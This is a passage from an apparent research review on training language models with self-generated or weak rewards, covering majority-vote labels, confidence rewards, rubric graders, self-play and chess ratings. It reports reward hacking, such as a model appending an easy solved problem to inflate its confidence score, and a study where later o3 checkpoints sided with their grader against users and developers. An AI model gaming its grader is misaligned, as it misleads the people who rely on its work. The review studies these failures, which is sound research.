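zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ affects only that problem, v pushes all the answers in the same direction, and λ is the strength of the shared push. With N problems, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training, but v gets a contribution from every problem. More problems therefore slow down the separate preferences without slowing the shared one, and a small accidental bias has longer to take over. The critical number of problems is roughly proportional to 1/λ², so doubling the strength of the shared push cuts it to about a quarter. A model that starts out confident is safer, because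 its separate preferences resist the push.

In a small transformer, the collapse disappeared when Ding removed the shared direction and returned when Ding restored that direction. This is good evidence for the mechanism. The theory was less successful at predicting which runs would fail, and it underestimated how often runs failed.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse. One is to stop training when accuracy starts falling on a small set of problems with known answers, but this requires an answer key again. Another is to train only on the problems where the vote is most decisive. The third is to take all the labels from the original model. This was stable and did about as well as updating the labels during training, which weakens the idea that a model can keep improving by improving its own labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*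 (2026) proposes checking the candidate answers with an outside tool before the vote, so that a popular mistake doesn't automatically become the label. This can work well, but it partly reintroduces verification.

### Rewarding confidence

A vote requires short answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, instead rewarded a measure called self-certainty, which is high when a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. At each position, self-certainty is the average of −ln(V × p) over the vocabulary, where V is the vocabulary size and p is each token's probability. With a vocabulary of four, equal probabilities give 0, a split of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent gives 0.43, and a split of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent gives 2.08. The reward for an answer is the average self-certainty over its tokens.

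A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved from 54.4 to 61.2 percent on MATH-500 after training on mathematics problems without answers, with its own confidence as the reward. Training with correct answers raised it to 63.6 percent. The paper's abstract describes the two methods as matching, which is a slight overstatement. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test that neither method had trained the model for, the confidence reward raised accuracy from 9.3 to 15.3 percent, while training on correct mathematics answers lowered it to 8.5 percent.

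The results for a model half the size need more caution. Its score on elementary mathematics problems rose from 0.2 to 71.1 percent, but training a model to be confident does not teach it elementary mathematics. The starting model responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and training mostly stopped this.

Zhao and colleagues also tried measuring confidence with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 steps, the model in training began adding an easy, already solved problem to the end of its answers, which raised their average certainty, and accuracy collapsed. Measuring confidence with the current model prevented this in their runs. When votes were used instead of confidence, the frozen version was more stable, probably because frozen labels are a fixed list of answers, whereas a frozen scorer will give a high score to any new text that raises its measured confidence.

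Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, reward the shape of the reasoning. A program groups the steps of an answer by similarity, draws a graph of the moves between groups, and gives a higher reward if neighboring groups are closely linked and no two groups are many steps apart. The program never looks at whether the answer is right. They compared this with other rewards on Qwen3-4B, using the same training problems and averaging over four mathematics tests:

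| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 64.51% |
| Majority vote | 71.12% |
| Agreement in meaning | 71.45% |
| Correct answers | 71.66% |
| Shape of the reasoning | 72.16% |

The four rewards measure very different things, yet the results are within about one percentage point of each other. In this experiment, having some further training seems to matter much more than what the training rewarded. Qwen3-4B was already a strong reasoning model, so it had plenty of ability to draw on, and not all of that ability came from predicting text.

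### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with increasingly useless rewards. The model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earns a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
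| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct ones. But the effect was largely confined to Qwen models. Llama and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, usually gained little or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than all the models' training data, even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained at most 4.5 points from the inferior rewards, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly better.

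Shao and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm itself favors what a model already tends to do. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach 1.2 times that, so the upper limit never affects it, while a token with a probability of 0.02 hits the limit at 0.024. Random rewards push both tokens up and down equally often, but the limits block more of the rare token's increases, so the model's common behaviors tend to become more common.

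One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code as part of its reasoning, though it can't run the code. It did this in 65 percent of its answers before training and more than 90 percent afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, and those without it 28.0 percent. These figures reproduce the starting score:

0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4

If every answer used code and nothing else changed, accuracy would be 60.9 percent, a gain of 11.5 points. Random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points, so the switch to code explains at most about half of that gain.

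Memorization may explain some of the rest. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6 percent of them word for word. Llama completed 3.8 percent. Neither model completed any problems from a newer set. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's arithmetic.

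One group concludes that leaked test problems explain the effect. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the question as open because another group found gains in models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the bias from GRPO's limits is too small to matter.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide the best evidence that memorization doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards. They applied the same training to versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. Near the start of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, the model was right 2.5 percent of the time, and correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 percentage points and random ones by 4.3. Slightly later, after the developers had begun a final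 stage of text prediction on selected, higher-quality data, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

The runs behind that average varied widely. Four of the eight reached between 59 and 77.5 percent, and the others gained little or nothing. In most of the later versions Mao and colleagues tested, random rewards added less than 10 points on average, and in some they made performance worse. Identifying the successful runs also requires an answer key.

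In a further test, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve the math problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The model cannot have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions and coin tosses, so in the successful runs it must have drawn on what it had learned from text.

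A base model's score can therefore greatly understate its ability. This matters for the ceiling argument because some of the improvement people credit to rewards comes from imitation. But millions of people can solve these elementary problems, so the experiments don't show superhuman ability.

### Getting more from a model without rewards

If the base model already has the ability, it should be usable without reinforcement learning. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) did this by changing only how a base model chooses its answers. Like sharpening, the method favors the most probable whole answers, not just the most probable token at each step. The model writes an answer, then rewrites everything after a randomly chosen point. The program compares the probabilities of the two versions and usually keeps the more probable one. After many repetitions, answers appear roughly in proportion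 to their original probability raised to a power, such as 4.

On MATH-500, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from about 50 to 75 percent, compared with 79 percent after reinforcement learning with correct answers. On a programming test, it did slightly better than the model trained on mathematics rewards. The MATH-500 result has the same contamination problem as the earlier ones. The method also requires much more computation per answer and, like sharpening, tends to favor mistakes to which the model assigns high probability.

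Anthropic's Internal Coherence Maximization, described in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), applies a similar idea to a whole set of labels. The program searches for labels to which the model assigns a high probability, given all the other labeled examples. The labels also shouldn't contradict each other, as they would if two different answers to one sum were both marked correct. The program starts with a few random labels, adds and revises others, and mostly keeps the changes that raise the total score on these two criteria.

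Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on correct ones at judging solutions to mathematics problems and spotting common misconceptions. They did better than models trained on labels from paid workers at judging which of two replies was more helpful. When asked whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, people are right about 60 percent of the time. The model was right about 80 percent of the time without seeing any correct labels.

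The blog result is a small example of a text predictor outperforming people at a task without an external reward. It fits the evidence from BrainBench, where models were better than neuroscientists at picking out real results. However, the method finds only concepts the model already uses. When the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing in the poems made that labeling more coherent than others.

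### Longer sums without an answer key

Arithmetic is a cleaner test of whether a model can go beyond its data by itself, because researchers know exactly which problems it has practiced. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) first used correct answers to teach a small language model to add numbers of up to six digits. The model then learned to add numbers of up to 29 digits through a method called SECToR, without being given any more correct answers.

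The model can solve a seven-digit sum slowly by adding the last pair of digits, writing down the result and the carry, and treating the rest as a six-digit sum. It then trains to give the seven-digit answer directly, and uses that skill to work out eight-digit sums. To catch mistakes, a program compares the answers the model reaches after different numbers of written steps and keeps those that agree.

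*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes models that progressed from 10-digit to 100-digit addition with no sign of leveling off. The models answered problems slightly longer than those they had trained on, then trained on their own answers. To filter out mistakes, the researchers used a vote among several separately trained models. If five models are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, at least three are right 99.1 percent of the time. Without a good filter, errors in one round become training data for the next, and accuracy eventually collapses.

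Addition suits this process unusually well. The same rule applies to every digit, so a longer sum requires no new method. There are many ways to get a 30-digit sum wrong, so wrong answers usually differ from one another, which makes voting reliable. Researchers can also raise the difficulty one digit at a time and generate as many problems as they like. By contrast, a new theorem may need an idea that no easier theorem used, and there is no obvious way to work up to it in equal steps. These models surpassed their training data by applying a known method to longer problems, and they are still worse at addition than a pocket calculator.

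### Human ratings and over-optimization

Most commercial assistants have also trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Often a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the language model trains to get high scores from it. A reward model can score millions of answers that no person will read. But it only approximates people's choices, so training a language model to maximize its scores also rewards answers that the reward model overrates.

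Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human ratings throughout would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and tracked how the large model's score changed as the small model's score rose.

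They measured how far a language model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of a standard statistical distance called the KL divergence. When a program simply picks the highest-scoring of n answers, the true score changes by

R = d × (α − β × d)

Here α describes how useful the reward model is at first, and β how quickly its errors reduce that usefulness as d grows. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at a gain of 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 10,000 answers raises d to about 2.9 and cuts the gain to 0.81, even though the small model's score rises. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d × (α − β × ln d), which also rises and then falls.

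Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results and delayed the decline. The curves are old now, and they compare one network's scores with another's, not with real people's judgements. But with self-generated rewards, too, the measured reward keeps rising after the real quality has begun to fall. Developers who train on human ratings therefore have to stop before the reward model's errors dominate, even if the raters can recognize work better than their own.

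### Rubrics and trained graders

Dividing a judgement into a rubric, a list of separate criteria with weights, can make it more reliable. For a medical question, the criteria might include naming the likely cause, asking about other medicines, and saying when to go to hospital. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share met. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues found that training with rubrics produced better answers to health questions than training with a judge's single overall score.

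Rubrics extend training to subjects without an answer key, but someone has to know which items to include. An excellent answer gets no extra credit for doing something that no item mentions, which is close to Silver and Sutton's complaint about experts who score a recipe without tasting the cake. The items can also be easier to satisfy than the purpose behind them, so a model may learn to mention every warning sign to every patient.

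Judging works better when checking is much easier than answering. In a test by He and colleagues, small Qwen models solved the kind of number puzzle that Park and colleagues used, where checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. The models marked their own solutions as correct or incorrect, following written instructions, and trained on the verdicts. At around 200 steps, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found wrong solutions that it marked as correct. Their accuracy then recovered, and real performance kept rising. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60 percent to more than 80. The base model succeeded with only one of two sets of checking instructions, so the quality of the judge mattered even on these easily checked puzzles.

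In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek applied trained judges to mathematical proofs, a much harder problem. A correct final answer doesn't show that a proof is valid, and many theorems have no final answer to compare. Experts therefore graded proofs written in ordinary language, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a failure. DeepSeek trained a language model to find the flaws in a proof and predict its grade. Since the model could get the grade right while inventing the flaws, DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether the criticisms were justified.

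DeepSeek then trained a proof-writing model on the initial grader's scores. The model also had to assess its own proofs, and it received a higher reward when its assessment was accurate, so reporting a gap was rewarded more than hiding it. As the proofs improved, they became harder to grade, so DeepSeek had the grader examine each difficult proof many times, used the checked criticisms to produce new labels, and trained the grader on those labels. In the later rounds, this process replaced the human experts.

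The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. With a large amount of computation, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, where the best human score was 90. This is the strongest case in this group of a judgement replacing a check, because the system outscored every Putnam contestant without a proof checker like Lean. But the validity of a proof, unlike the quality of an essay or a business plan, doesn't depend on anyone's taste, so a grader that looks more carefully gets closer to the truth. The experts' grades also gave the process a reliable starting point.

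### Siding with the grader

A judge's errors matter more if training leads a model to seek the judge's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favoured.

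Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to seek its grader's approval as well as to do the task. These goals mostly coincide when the grader is a sound proof checker, because only a valid proof will pass. They conflict when the grader is a person or a trained judge who prefers a wrong answer. A model that is better than its judge may be able to identify such errors, and if it has learned to favour approval over correctness, it will give the answer that the judge prefers.

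## Self-play between language models

Two copies of a Go program can improve by playing each other because the rules determine who won, however weak or strong the players are. Conversation has no such rules, so researchers who want to train language models this way need some other means of scoring them. They have tried simple games, a programming language that checks answers, and the models' own judgement.

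Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, all of these systems start with a language model that has already learned from human text, even those with "zero" in their names. Random play is enough to produce a winner in Go, but a language model with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would write any particular five-token sentence about once in 3 × 10²³ attempts, so it would practically never ask or answer a sensible question.

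### Games with a winner

*Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (2019) introduced Adversarial Taboo, a game in which an attacker receives a secret word, such as "banana", and tries to get a defender to say it without realizing it. The attacker can talk about anything related to the word but can't say the word itself. The defender can announce a guess at any time, winning if it is right and losing if it is wrong. If neither player wins within a fixed number of turns, the game is a draw. A program can referee by searching the conversation for the word.

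Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models this way, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using secret words from a list of 50,000 common ones. The models couldn't reliably follow the rules at first, so before self-play the researchers trained them to imitate the winners of games played by OpenAI's GPT-4, a much stronger player. Each model then played both roles and learned from the results, and its scores on a range of reasoning tests kept rising over three rounds of self-play.

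*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no stronger player. One model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, in which each player gets one card from a three-card deck. The model writes out its reasoning before each move and earns 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Even the poker game takes some thought, since a player who faces a bet while holding the jack, the lowest card, has to work out that folding loses one chip and calling loses two.

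The two sides of a game often have unequal chances. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the first player has an advantage. The training program therefore keeps a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracts it from the result. If the first player averages +0.3, a win (+1) counts as 0.7 and a loss (−1) as −1.3. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

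The table shows average scores on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, after 400 training steps. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger Qwen model.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
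| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play did better than imitation with every model, but the games can't have taught the models much mathematics. Tic-tac-toe has fewer than 400,000 possible sequences of moves, and Kuhn poker is smaller still. Yet Kuhn poker alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 34.0 to 43.4 percent. The gains were small for the last two models in the table, which had already been trained further after text prediction. Self-play probably brought out habits that the base models had learned from text, such as working through the possible cases one by one. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 classify the models' reasoning late in training, it found case-by-case reasoning in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of mathematics solutions.

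Some of the improvement may come simply from learning to make valid moves. Before training, the base model won 17.5 percent of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a program that moved at random won 24.5 percent, probably because the base model made many invalid moves. After training, its win rate in Pig, a dice game it never practiced, rose from 0.2 to 99.8 percent. Over six games, the self-play model won 59.5 percent on average and a model with ordinary instruction tuning won 57.6 percent, so self-play didn't take it far beyond standard training.

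The choice of opponent did matter. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the trained model's win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 percent, but its scores on the reasoning tests leveled off. In self-play, its win rate stayed between 50 and 53 percent. This is some evidence that evenly matched opponents help, an effect the Go experiments did not measure separately.

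### A setter, a solver and Python

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, replaced the game with programming problems that a model sets for itself. The interpreter for Python, a programming language, acts as referee. A round works like this:

1. As the setter, the model looks at a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one, consisting of a short program and an input.
2. Python runs the program to find the output. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.
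3. As the solver, the model sees part of the problem and tries to supply the rest.
4. Python checks the answers.
5. Training updates the model in both roles.

Suppose the program adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list. With the input [1, 2, 3, 4], the output is 20. In one kind of problem, the solver gets the program and the input and has to predict the output. In another, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that works, so [2, 4] is also correct. In the third, it has to write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs, and Python tests the program on pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

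The setter's reward depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. It is 0 if r is 0 or 1, and 1 − r otherwise. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.5 for a problem that the solver gets right four times and 0.875 for one that it gets right once. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest problems that the solver can sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty. Impossible problems, which would give the solver nothing to learn from, get no reward.

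The table compares Absolute Zero with ordinary RLVR, starting from the same two 7-billion-parameter models. The last column is the average of the other two.

| Starting model | Further training | Code | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, 8,500 math problems | 54.0% | 38.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, 57,000 math problems | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
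| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | RLVR, 22,000 coding problems | 60.0% | 28.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |

Absolute Zero's headline result is a score of 50.4 percent, against 48.6 percent for the best earlier model of its size, but the two were trained from different starting models. When Absolute Zero started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 1.8 points below the best RLVR model. It also scored slightly below RLVR when both started from Llama 3.1. Its clearest success was with the coding model, whose mathematics improved far more from practice on its own programs than from practice on 22,000 coding problems.

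Problems that a model invents can therefore be about as useful as problems written by people, as long as something reliable checks the answers. The contest between setter and solver seems to matter less. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, Qwen2.5-7B's average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4 percent, so most of the gain came from practice with checked answers. The gain also grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

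### Models that also referee

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the interpreter as well. Two copies of a base model take the roles of setter and solver, and each trains while the other stays fixed. The setter writes mathematics questions in ordinary language. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, as in other training that uses a majority vote. If a share p of the answers match the label, the setter's reward is

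1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

with a deduction for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.4 when p is 0.2 or 0.8, and 0 when all the answers agree. The solver then trains on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers matched.

In Absolute Zero, r measures how often the solver is right, but in R-Zero, p measures only how often the solver's answers agree with each other. R-Zero therefore rewards the setter for questions that split the solver's vote, which are the ones where the vote is least likely to be right. An ambiguous question can also earn a high reward.

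The researchers ran four rounds, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 42.6 percent on seven mathematics tests. They also tried a version in which one model played both roles. They used Google's Gemini to judge how many of the labels were correct.

| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels | Score, one model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
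| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 43.9% | 33.8% |

With two models, the score peaked in the third round, but 5.5 of the 6.5 points gained came in the first. With one model, the score peaked in the first round. The questions got harder each round, and the solver's vote became less accurate.

Incorrect labels explain at most part of the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse after the first round, when 70.6 percent of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes that output less varied and amplifies the model's biases.

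While the gains last, they are surprisingly close to those from training on correct answers. Ordinary RLVR on human-labeled problems, starting from the same base model, averaged only 0.6 points more than R-Zero on the seven tests. R-Zero followed by RLVR scored 2.35 points higher than RLVR alone, although the combination also involved more training. *SeRL* (Fang et al.) similarly reports that self-play with a majority vote did about as well as training on good problems with checked answers.

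R-Zero beat Absolute Zero on mathematics with all four base models that Huang and colleagues tested, though R-Zero trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 78.2 percent with SPIRAL's games, 79.6 percent with R-Zero and 80.8 percent with ordinary RLVR. The comparison is rough because the papers reported different scores for the untrained model, 73.4 and 68.2 percent. Still, similar scores from such different rewards suggest that much of the ability was already in the base model.

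A program can compare answers to mathematics questions, but responses to open-ended instructions are harder to check. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to such instructions, using an instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The same model writes an instruction as the setter and several responses as the solver. A reward model scores the responses, and the solver is trained to raise the score while the setter is trained to lower it.

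In some runs, the game degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests with Python code, whether or not that helped. Kuba and colleagues therefore had a frozen copy of the original model rate each exchange on a seven-point scale and added the rating to both players' rewards, rewarding both for sensible exchanges. They report that training could then remain stable more or less indefinitely, though this doesn't mean that the model kept improving.

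The setter's instructions changed during training. After 500 steps, it generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 meters using only a scuba tank, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. A setter can lower the solver's score by generating requests that nobody could fulfill, and practice on such requests probably teaches the solver very little.

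GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's, counting ties separately, so a model no better than the original would win about a third of the time. The self-play model won 40.6 percent of comparisons, and a model trained with the same reward model on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, won 40.9 percent. Further self-play raised the Alpaca model's win rate to 43.1 percent with the quality rating and lowered it to 40.0 percent without it. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that, without checkable answers, the quality of the reward model limits how good the solver can become.

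*SCOPE* (2026) gives the judge more information. The judge, a frozen copy of the base model, reads a source document, writes a marking scheme for each task and scores the solver's answers against it. The documents supply information from outside the model, but the judge still has to interpret them, and because it is frozen, it doesn't improve with the solver.

### The argument against a "ChatGPT-Zero"

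A participant in an online forum discussion argued that there can be no "ChatGPT-Zero", a language model that improves through self-play as AlphaGo Zero did. The participant first asked where the improvement could come from. A system can gather new data, or use computation to work out things its existing data imply.

In Go, the rules determine a tree of every possible game, and each line a program explores gives it accurate information about that tree. Nothing outside the tree matters to a Go player, so more computation can keep producing better play. A language model that trains on another model's judgements gets no new facts about the world, and it has no equivalent of the tree to search. It can learn to give its best existing answers more quickly and reliably, but these gains soon end. Once it produces only answers that it would rate as good, its ratings no longer separate the better ones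 from the rest. If training continues, it is likely to produce strange text that the judging model wrongly rates highly.

Other participants replied that a limited improvement can still be large. If a model recognizes good answers more easily than it produces them, it can keep improving until it does both equally well. The original argument exempts mathematics and code, where a program can check each step, and systems that identify what they most need to know and then ask a person or run an experiment.

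R-Zero's results fit well with the participant's argument that such methods stop working after two or three rounds, since its largest model peaked in the third. The reply is also right, because R-Zero gained nearly as much as RLVR, which uses correct answers.

Absolute Zero falls under the exception because running a new Python program can produce a fact the model did not know, and there is no end to the programs it could run. SPIRAL's games have exact rules and complete game trees, but the trees are so small that a model soon has nothing left to learn from them. An external referee is therefore not enough for continued progress, because the game must also keep supplying new problems. Even then, a model can learn only what the game's rules contain, so no number of Python programs would be enough for it to learn which drug works.

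### Longer runs

Most later systems have had the same trouble as R-Zero. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that most setter-and-solver systems still plateau early. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes collapse as the normal outcome when a system fails to control what enters its training data or to tie its rewards to reality.

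Several groups blame the setter. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that R-Zero's setter stagnates early, at about the time the solver stops improving. The paper suggests that this is because ordinary language has nothing like a game's rules to verify questions. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that a batch of questions can look varied while calling for the same reasoning, and that a setter can return to old kinds of question in later rounds. R-Zero's penalty for repetition misses both problems because it compares only the wording of questions within one batch.

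Setting problems at the right difficulty isn't enough either. *SQL-Zero* (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to write database queries. The share of hard but solvable problems fell in the second round and recovered in the third, but the later rounds didn't add to the first round's gain, and the questions the setter model wrote became less varied. The researchers ran each version only once, so they can't say what caused the plateau.

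The best evidence that self-play can last longer comes from formal mathematics. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) had one role, the setter, write theorems and another, the solver, prove them, while the proof checker Lean checked the proofs. They argue that in long runs the setter learns to earn its reward with artificially complicated theorems that don't help the solver. To prevent this, they have the language model also judge whether a new theorem would be useful for reaching a goal, and steer the setter away from useless ones.

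With this guidance, self-play continued for 200 rounds. In fewer than 80, it passed the level at which the researchers' best ordinary reinforcement learning run was expected to flatten out, which makes it the clearest case here of self-play beating RLVR. By the end, the 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model, although the larger model had only four attempts at each problem.

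This result depended on a language model's judgement, but only to choose which problems were worth trying. Lean checked the proofs, so a poor judgement could waste an attempt but couldn't lead the system to reward a false proof. The system therefore falls under the forum argument's exception for mathematics. In R-Zero and Language Self-Play, by contrast, a model's errors of judgement directly affect the solver's reward.

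## What general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 can and cannot do

An experiment can change one reward at a time, but commercial models are trained on a largely undisclosed mixture of text, human ratings and checked answers, so their abilities show only what the combination achieves. Their weaknesses are also useful evidence, because they show where training on an enormous amount of text about a subject wasn't enough.

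### Chess ratings

Chess is a useful test because much has been written about it and engines can measure any player's strength. In October 2026, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen of Princeton University rated several models in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. Each model played 32 games, four against each of eight engines rated between 1,978 and 2,865 on a scale based on Lichess. The commercial models ran at high reasoning effort.

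| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |
| Queen (Princeton's own model) | 2,697 |
| Median international master | 2,560 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2,201 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2,071 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1,822 |

On these figures, Gemini would score about 4.5 points in 100 games against the median grandmaster. The real gap may be wider, because the grandmaster's rating comes from fast games. After 32 games against these opponents, the rating of a player of Sol's strength has a margin of error of about 175 points either way, so Gemini's lead over Sol could be chance.

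Commercial models play chess better than the average player but not nearly as well as grandmasters, even though public archives contain huge numbers of grandmasters' games.

### One model, four ratings

The chess rating of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, depends heavily on the test. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) rated it at 758 with low reasoning effort, on a scale based on the website Chess.com. The public leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* lists it at 1,334. After o3 won an exhibition tournament in August 2025, the organizers estimated its human rating at 1,686, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) rated it at 1,948.

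The highest of these ratings is less impressive than it looks, because a player who moves at random scores 1,524 in the same pool. Maia-1100, the small network that imitates amateurs, scores 2,220 there, and no language model beat it. The leaderboard rates Maia-1100 at only 1,628. o3's ratings in the two pools differ by more than 600 points, but it trails Maia-1100 by similar margins, 272 points in the first pool and 294 on the leaderboard. Its lead over the random player varies much more, from 424 points in the first pool to 934 on the leaderboard.

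The format of the test also affects the results. In LLM Chess, a model has to request the board and the list of legal moves, gets no record of earlier moves, and loses if it keeps giving invalid responses. Against an opponent that moved at random, models without special training for reasoning lost 72 percent of their games through invalid responses and hardly any by checkmate. In ChessArena, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of the legal moves raised its rating from 1,616 to 1,819.

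Newer models are much stronger. These ratings all come from the leaderboard, which has tested some of the models in only a few games:

| Model | Released | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | 204 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1,643 | 118 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1,334 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high effort) | February 2026 | 2,178 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (high effort) | July 2026 | 1,587 | 23 |
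| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | September 2026 | 1,996 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | November 2026 | 1,867 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | November 2026 | 2,243 | 13 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating almost matches Princeton's, but GPT-5.6-Sol's is 484 points lower, too large a difference to be due to chance. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest rating of any language model, with a margin of error of about 200 points. The leaderboard converts that rating to roughly 2,132 on the international federation's scale, the level of a strong amateur.

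Reasoning before each move can greatly improve a model's play. Gemini 3 Flash is rated 328 with minimal reasoning and 1,866 with medium reasoning. Not every model benefits, however. GPT-5.5's rating stays between 378 and 523 at every effort level from low to extra high.

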